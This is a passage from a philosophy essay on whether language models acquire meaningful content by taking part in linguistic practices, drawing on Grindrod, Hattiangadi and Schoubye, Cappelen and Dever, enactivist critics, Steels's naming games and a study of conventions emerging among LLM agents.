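| Projected | Biological | A lack of purposes doesn't set machines apart from bacteria or plants. A machine still has no content without life or a brain's causal powers. Searle's view is roughly this, with causal powers as the requirement. |
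| Projected | Social | A machine needs neither life nor purposes beforehand, only a part in a language. Villalobos's two claims imply this if he gives up the restriction to living things. |

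## Whether language models take part in the practices that give content

If content comes from taking part in a language, chatbots are the obvious machines to consider, because people talk to them every day, correct them and accept corrections from them. But a chatbot can do this only because engineers trained it on an enormous amount of text that people wrote for one another, and that training is different from taking part in a conversation.

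### Learning from the record

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, which works on tokens, usually words or parts of words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes how engineers train one. In pre-training, the model receives text with a token missing and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the correct token. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model on more specific material, such as questions with good answers. They may also have people rate its output and then make well-rated output more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

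When somebody uses the chatbot, its weights normally don't change. The model receives the conversation so far as a single text and calculates probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) contrasts language models with infants, who learn to talk by interacting with a community of speakers and the world they share. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan thinks it still does this after training on human feedback. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the model does nothing else. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever give the example of Michael Jordan, who is a basketball player but is other things too.

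Someone can learn from the record of a practice without taking part in it, and can still take part later. Suppose a woman has read the minutes of every meeting of her village council. She knows how the members use "point of order" and can often guess what one of them will say next, but she has never taken part in a meeting, and nobody has ever ruled her out of order. If the village then elects her to the council, her reading will make her useful from the first day. So to find out whether a language model takes part in a practice, we have to look at what happens when people use it.

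### Four conditions

None of the social accounts of content comes with a checklist for machines, but they suggest four conditions:

- Lasting mutual change: the participants change each other, and the changes last long enough to affect their later dealings.
- Coordination about coordination: they can act on the way they act together, as Tomas did when he corrected Ana's "hup" on the landing.
- Being held to correct use: somebody who misuses a word gets it wrong by a standard other than what the listener happened to expect.
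- A shared world: both participants can respond to the thing they are talking about.

Villalobos's account relies on mutual change and on coordination about coordination. Davidson's triangle adds a shared world, and Davidson, Hutto and Myin all stress correctness. A system could meet some of these conditions and not others, so the accounts might lead to different conclusions about it.

### One corrected word

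A baker asks a chatbot to write labels for her shop and describes a flat, dimpled bread with salt on top. The chatbot produces a label reading "focaccia". She types that the bread isn't focaccia, because it has no oil, and that her customers call it flatbread. The chatbot produces an apology and a new label, and uses "flatbread" for the rest of the conversation.

The baker's correction is now part of the text the model receives, and this makes "flatbread" more probable whenever the bread comes up again. The model's weights haven't changed, so if she starts a new conversation the next day, the correction won't be in the text, and the same description may well produce "focaccia" again.

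Some chatbots also store notes about their users, so the software might save "the user's bread has no oil, call it flatbread" and insert it into the text of later conversations. The company might also use the conversation for further training, which would slightly change the model's weights for all users. The baker has also learned to mention the oil at the start of a conversation.

| Where the correction is | How long it lasts | What it affects |
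|---|---|---|
| The text of the conversation | Until the conversation ends or becomes too long for the model to take in | The rest of that conversation |
| A stored note | Until somebody deletes it | The baker's later conversations |
| The weights, if the company trains on the conversation | As long as the company uses that model or builds on it | Every user's conversations, very slightly |
| The baker's memory | Possibly for years | How she describes her bread to anybody |

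A model with fixed weights and no stored notes therefore meets the condition of lasting mutual change only within a conversation. This may not matter much, because we still take people to mean what they say when brain damage prevents them from forming new lasting memories. Some of them rely on notebooks, much as a chatbot can rely on stored notes.

However, these people learned to talk by talking, and their earlier conversations changed both them and the people around them. In pre-training, the writers' texts change the model's weights, but the model doesn't affect the writers. Training on human feedback is closer to a loop, because the model's output affects what the raters do, and their ratings affect the model. But the raters may never interact with the model again after their ratings have changed it, so the two don't build a shared history as Ana and Tomas did on the stairs.

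### Correction and correctness

Coordination about coordination is easier to find. The baker's message was about how the baker and the chatbot should use a word, and the chatbot changed its use accordingly. Chatbots can also start such exchanges, for example by asking whether "boot" means a shoe or part of a car. On Villalobos's account, communication is coordinated behaviour without any transfer of content, so he can't object that the chatbot didn't grasp what the baker meant. If a correction between two people counts as acting on their coordination, he needs a reason to exclude the baker's correction of the chatbot.

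People hold chatbots to standards of correct use, since users complain about mistakes and raters mark them down. This doesn't show that chatbots take part in the practice, because readers also complain about mistakes in dictionaries, which don't take part in it. Unlike a dictionary's, a chatbot's later output depends on the complaint, but we still need to know whether the chatbot is following a standard or just going along with the user.

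The baker could test this by making a bad correction. Suppose she types that "flatbread" means a kind of lemonade. If the chatbot starts to offer drink recipes for flatbread, it is adapting to her and not to English. If it produces an objection and repeats it when she insists, something other than her approval is guiding its output. Even then, the standard might only be what most writers say. If everyone in a village were wrong about its well, a model trained only on the villagers' letters would probably repeat their mistake.

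Grindrod discusses a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training on human feedback helps give language models content. When people rate answers for truth, the training pushes the model towards output that fits the world, not just output that resembles earlier text. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content, because pre-training accounts for most of what impresses us about these models. But a procedure can add little to a model's abilities and still change its status. A medical student may know no more the day after she qualifies than the day before, but patients can now hold her to a doctor's standards. A better objection is that raters can only reward what they believe is true, so they also pass on their own mistakes.

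### Whose world?

Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system can't take full part in the human practice of telling truth from falsehood because it doesn't inhabit the world that speakers share. Cappelen and Dever reply that there is only one world and language models are in it. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on Davidson to argue similarly that generative AI intervenes in the one world there is instead of creating separate ones. But even an atlas on a shelf is in that world, and Davidson's triangle also requires both participants to respond to the same thing.

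Cappelen and Dever also argue that being told about something is a way of responding to it. They tell ChatGPT that a bag contains 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that somebody has drawn a marble at random. It gives 99.9% confidence that the marble is red. When they add that the marble is small, the figure drops to 0%, although ChatGPT then calls blue only "highly likely". So the output depends on evidence about the marbles, even though the evidence arrives as text. People also know about Aristotle only through what others have written.

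This is a good reply to the claim that a model has no contact with things outside language. It is less convincing as an argument that the model takes part in the practices that give content, because the baker can look at the dough, while the chatbot has only her report. Cappelen and Dever answer that one can check testimony against more testimony. That works for testimony about Aristotle, but if the baker is the only person who has seen this dough, there is no other testimony to check hers against.

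The gap is smaller when a system can take in images or use tools. Suppose a programmer and an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) are repairing a program together. The programmer types that the program gives the right total, but the agent runs it and reports a different number. The programmer then runs it again and gets the same number as the agent. Both have responded to the same result, and either could have corrected the other. Some current systems therefore come close to sharing a world with their users where files and programs are concerned, although they mostly depend on reports and photographs for bread.

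### The case against meaning

One might think all this is beside the point because a chatbot's words don't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
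3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

Their example for the first premise is a speaker called Sita. She sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that Sita said something false. If so, what she meant by "bat" depends on her intentions and not on the most natural interpretation.

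They extend this to all words, because any set of marks belongs to infinitely many possible languages and a speaker has to connect her words to the conventions of one of them. Her intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and that the animal concept explains why she spoke.

For the second premise, they point out that tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and that the word "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The same type of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that anything in the network indicates which kind of data it is processing. They then imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics, a model trained on them would plausibly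 end up with the same weights as one trained on English. So the weights seem to depend on patterns among words and not on what the words mean.

The point about the code for "bat" is weaker than it looks. As Grindrod explains, a model starts with one vector, or list of numbers, for each word, but then replaces it with a weighted sum that includes the vectors of the surrounding words. Suppose the first number in a vector is high for words that occur near talk of animals, and the second for words that occur near talk of sport. Let "bat" start as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "wicket" as (0, 2). If "bat" and its neighbour count equally, the new vectors are:

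near "cave": ½(1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5)

near "wicket": ½(1, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5)

Real models use far longer vectors and learn how much weight to give each neighbour, but they can separate the two uses of "bat" in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that two vectors can differ without either being *about* an animal. That is right, but the problem is then that nothing connects either use to bats, rather than that the model can't tell the two uses apart.

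The imaginary community illustrates that problem, but semantic externalists would expect such a case, since they think a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker. They hold that two people with identical brains could mean different things by the same word if they had learned it in different communities. Likewise, the same weights could produce words about bats in our community and about something else in the imaginary one. The example shows that the weights alone don't determine meaning, but it leaves open whether the weights and the community together do.

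### Borrowed words

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the externalist answer with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano on an unreliable website, where she reads that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. She is still talking about Peano, although everything she believes about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from people who use them meaningfully.

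Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy has to *intend* to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. This shows that copying a name isn't always enough, but not that ordinary speakers need a special intention each time. The aardvark's owner did something unusual by giving the name to something else, and Lucy may refer to Peano simply because she didn't do this.

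Grindrod develops the idea that one can borrow meaning from an existing language. He thinks philosophers have asked too often whether models meet the conditions for having *thoughts* with content, when they should have asked what makes *words* meaningful. He uses two theories of word meaning.

According to the philosopher Gareth Evans, a community maintains a body of information connected with each name. Producers can deal with the named thing directly and add to the information. Consumers use the name relying on what producers have supplied, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle. Grindrod thinks that models can be consumers but never producers. He mentions that models with only pre-training can often complete texts in a way that shows whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organisation, which he takes as evidence that they have absorbed the relevant information. Evans thought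 that a speaker must intend to join a naming practice, so Grindrod has to drop that part of the theory.

Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. Just as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped, people go on using a word because earlier uses served a purpose for speakers and hearers. A new use has a meaning if it belongs to that lineage. An ant that happens to trace the word "bat" in the sand doesn't continue any lineage, but Grindrod thinks a model does, because people's purposes in using words help explain where the words occur in the training text, and so why the model produces them.

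Both theories make it plausible that the chatbot's "flatbread" is an English word with its English meaning. But a recorded announcement that a train is late is also in English and can be true or false, and nobody infers from this that the loudspeaker has thoughts. Grindrod makes a stronger claim about models, because he compares them with ordinary speakers and not with recordings. A model does combine words in new ways and adapt them to what a user has written. But if that is what separates it from a loudspeaker, meaning no longer comes just from the words' history, and we must again ask what the model does in a conversation.

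Grindrod accepts that ambiguity remains a problem for him, since he can't appeal to the model's intentions. He mentions a proposal that later events can settle what a word referred to. In the baker's conversation, the correction and the new label would then help determine which bread the first label was about. The proposal fits a social account well, because the two sides settle the meaning together. Sita's case is harder for it to handle, since her listeners all agreed on the wrong bat.

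Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbots are so useful by appealing to what they call ersatz meaning. Somebody who finds the ant's trail can give it ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it and reading it as a sentence. On their account, users do the same with a chatbot's output because this often leads them to true beliefs. When a chatbot produces the sentence "A bat is a mammal that can fly", readers take "bat" to mean the animal, since otherwise the sentence would be useless to them. But this makes the chatbot's reliability look puzzling, because an ant's trail would hardly ever correctly answer a question somebody had just asked. Training explains why a chatbot's output often does, and that explanation has to include the fact that people wrote the training texts to tell one another things.

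Their first premise also conflicts with the social accounts of content. If nobody had any content before there was language, the first speakers can't have given their words meaning through intentions that already had content. So only someone who rejects Villalobos's second claim can use this premise to exclude machines. Grindrod suggests a compromise in which intentions may have been needed to set up linguistic conventions but not to follow them.

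### From answers to a mind

Cappelen and Dever go much further than Grindrod. They start from what they regard as simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it. They then apply to ChatGPT the connections we rely on with people. Anyone who reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anyone who knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

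An obvious objection is that the words "understands" and "answers" already assume the conclusion. They reply that they are offering evidence and not a definition. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might not be. They think stories about systems that talk without understanding likewise show only that the evidence could mislead us.

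But the strength of the evidence depends on what else would produce it. Suppose a system that understands a question answers it correctly 95 times in 100. If a system without understanding would do so only once in 100, a correct answer is 95 times as likely with understanding as without it. But if training on human text would allow a system without understanding to answer correctly 90 times in 100, a correct answer is only about 1.06 times as likely with understanding, so it is almost no evidence of understanding. With people we can usually ignore this possibility, because children don't learn to answer questions by studying statistical patterns in large collections of text.

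Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that nobody has shown that such training produces good answers without producing understanding. This is why answers to questions unlike anything in the training text are better evidence of understanding than naming the capital of France. Their argument works better against Searle, who would say that a model's words have only borrowed intentionality. They point out that somebody who learns from others that quarks come in three colours has borrowed her thought too, since she could think about quarks only once she had learned the word. If borrowed thoughts cannot be beliefs, then she lacks many of the beliefs we would normally say she has.

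### Language as something bodies do

The enactivists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann would reject the comparison with somebody who learns about quarks, because that person was already a speaker with a body and a life. They see language as an activity, not as text that a model could capture completely. They argue that language models lack three of its features: embodiment, participation and precariousness. They conclude that present models aren't linguistic agents in the way humans are.

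Their main example is "algospeak", the coded language that people use online to get past automatic moderation. Somebody might write "unalive" instead of "kill" because a platform would otherwise hide her post. A model can learn from the record what "unalive" means and use it correctly, but the people who invented such words had something to say and stood to lose their audience. The example shows that stakes drive changes in a language. It is less clear that each speaker needs such stakes, since most people who use a new word did not help invent it.

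Stephen Downes objects that he knows of nobody who claims that language models capture the whole of a language. He may be right, but Birhane and McGann could drop their point about completeness and still argue that the models lack bodies and have nothing to lose.

Noller (2025), who shares much of their approach, replies more directly in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*. He starts from the view that thinking involves the body, its surroundings, its activity and its tools. He calls language models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making through dialogue rather than through a body. He treats them as parts of an extended human activity, so he doesn't infer that they are independent subjects. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes ChatGPT as a library that talks, which lacks autonomous agency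 but can sustain genuine conversations.

On Noller's view, the baker and the chatbot wrote the label together, but the purpose was the baker's. This describes the exchange well, but Birhane and McGann could accept it and still say that only the baker was speaking. They would then disagree with Noller about whether a participant needs purposes of its own. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that theories built around human speakers often fit language models badly, and such theories rarely had to account for participants without purposes of their own.

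### A game of names

So far, a human has always been on the other side of the conversation and could have supplied all the content. If two machines coordinate, no human interpreter takes part. The computer scientist Luc Steels studied how a group of machines could arrive at a shared vocabulary by playing what he called naming games.

In a simple version, the players see the same object and take turns in pairs. The speaker says one of the names it knows for the object, chosen at random, or invents one if it knows none. If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds it to its list. If the hearer does know it, both players delete all their other names. Here is a game with four players, A to D:

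| Turn | Speaker and hearer | Name | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | wabo | wabo | wabo | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | tiki | wabo | wabo | tiki | tiki |
| 3 | B to C | wabo | wabo | wabo | tiki, wabo | tiki |
| 4 | D to A | tiki | wabo, tiki | wabo | tiki, wabo | tiki |
| 5 | C to A | wabo | wabo | wabo | wabo | tiki |
| 6 | A to D | wabo | wabo | wabo | wabo | tiki, wabo |
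| 7 | B to D | wabo | wabo | wabo | wabo | wabo |

All four now use "wabo", although no player aimed at general agreement or knew what the others were doing. The result depended on chance. If C had said "tiki" on turn 5, A and C would both have kept only "tiki", and three of the four players would then have been using that name.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tried a related game with language models. In the standard setup, 24 agents ran on the same model. The software repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained points, and otherwise both lost the same number. The researchers showed each agent its last five rounds, with both players' choices and the scores, and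 asked it to predict what a player would do next. They didn't mention a wider group or tell the agent that it was playing.

Two agents choosing at random from ten letters would match one time in ten on their first meeting. With each of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. Groups using three of the models agreed by round 15, counted across the population, while those using the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

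The groups settled on some letters more often than others. With the full alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. But two of the models showed no significant initial preference among the ten letters, and their groups still favoured particular ones. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two letters. An agent almost always repeated its letter after a success and switched after a failure. The preference appeared in the third round. In one model, after failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. So a bias that was absent from the agents' first choices emerged after they had interacted.

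Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the rival letter. When there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. More were needed when the group had settled on a letter that the agents tended to favour.

### Convention or content?

These agents do change one another, and their convention lasts as long as the game goes on. But all the changes are in the record of recent rounds that the software gives each agent. If somebody erased the records, the agents would choose as they did at the start, and the agreed letter would have no advantage beyond any preference the model already had for it.

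They meet none of the other conditions. An agent can choose M, but it can't propose that everyone use M or complain when another agent doesn't. M also stands for nothing, whereas the players in Steels's game at least name an object. An agent that chooses Q when the others choose M therefore fails to match them, but it hasn't said anything false. When a determined minority moves the group from M to Q, nobody has corrected a mistake. The convention resembles driving on the left, which coordinates drivers without describing anything.

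One could change the game so that the score depended on what the words were about. The agents might see pictures of mushrooms and score points only if they used one word for the poisonous ones and another for the rest. Agreement would no longer be enough, because if all 24 agreed on the wrong word for a mushroom, none of them would score. If they could also write to one another about how to use the words, they could find out who was wrong and change the practice. Such a game would meet all four conditions to some degree, and a defender of a social account would then have to credit the agents with a little content or name a further condition.

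Agents that do practical work already write to one another in ordinary language. When they write in English, Grindrod can say that their words have the meanings English speakers gave them, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the messages mean nothing until a person reads them. The second answer is harder to accept when the messages guide work that no person is following. Suppose one agent writes that a file is missing, and another looks, finds it and replies that it is there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the first message wasn't false, even though the second agent checked and corrected it. A social account can call it false, because the two agents used a word from a public language, responded to the same file and had a way to settle which was wrong.
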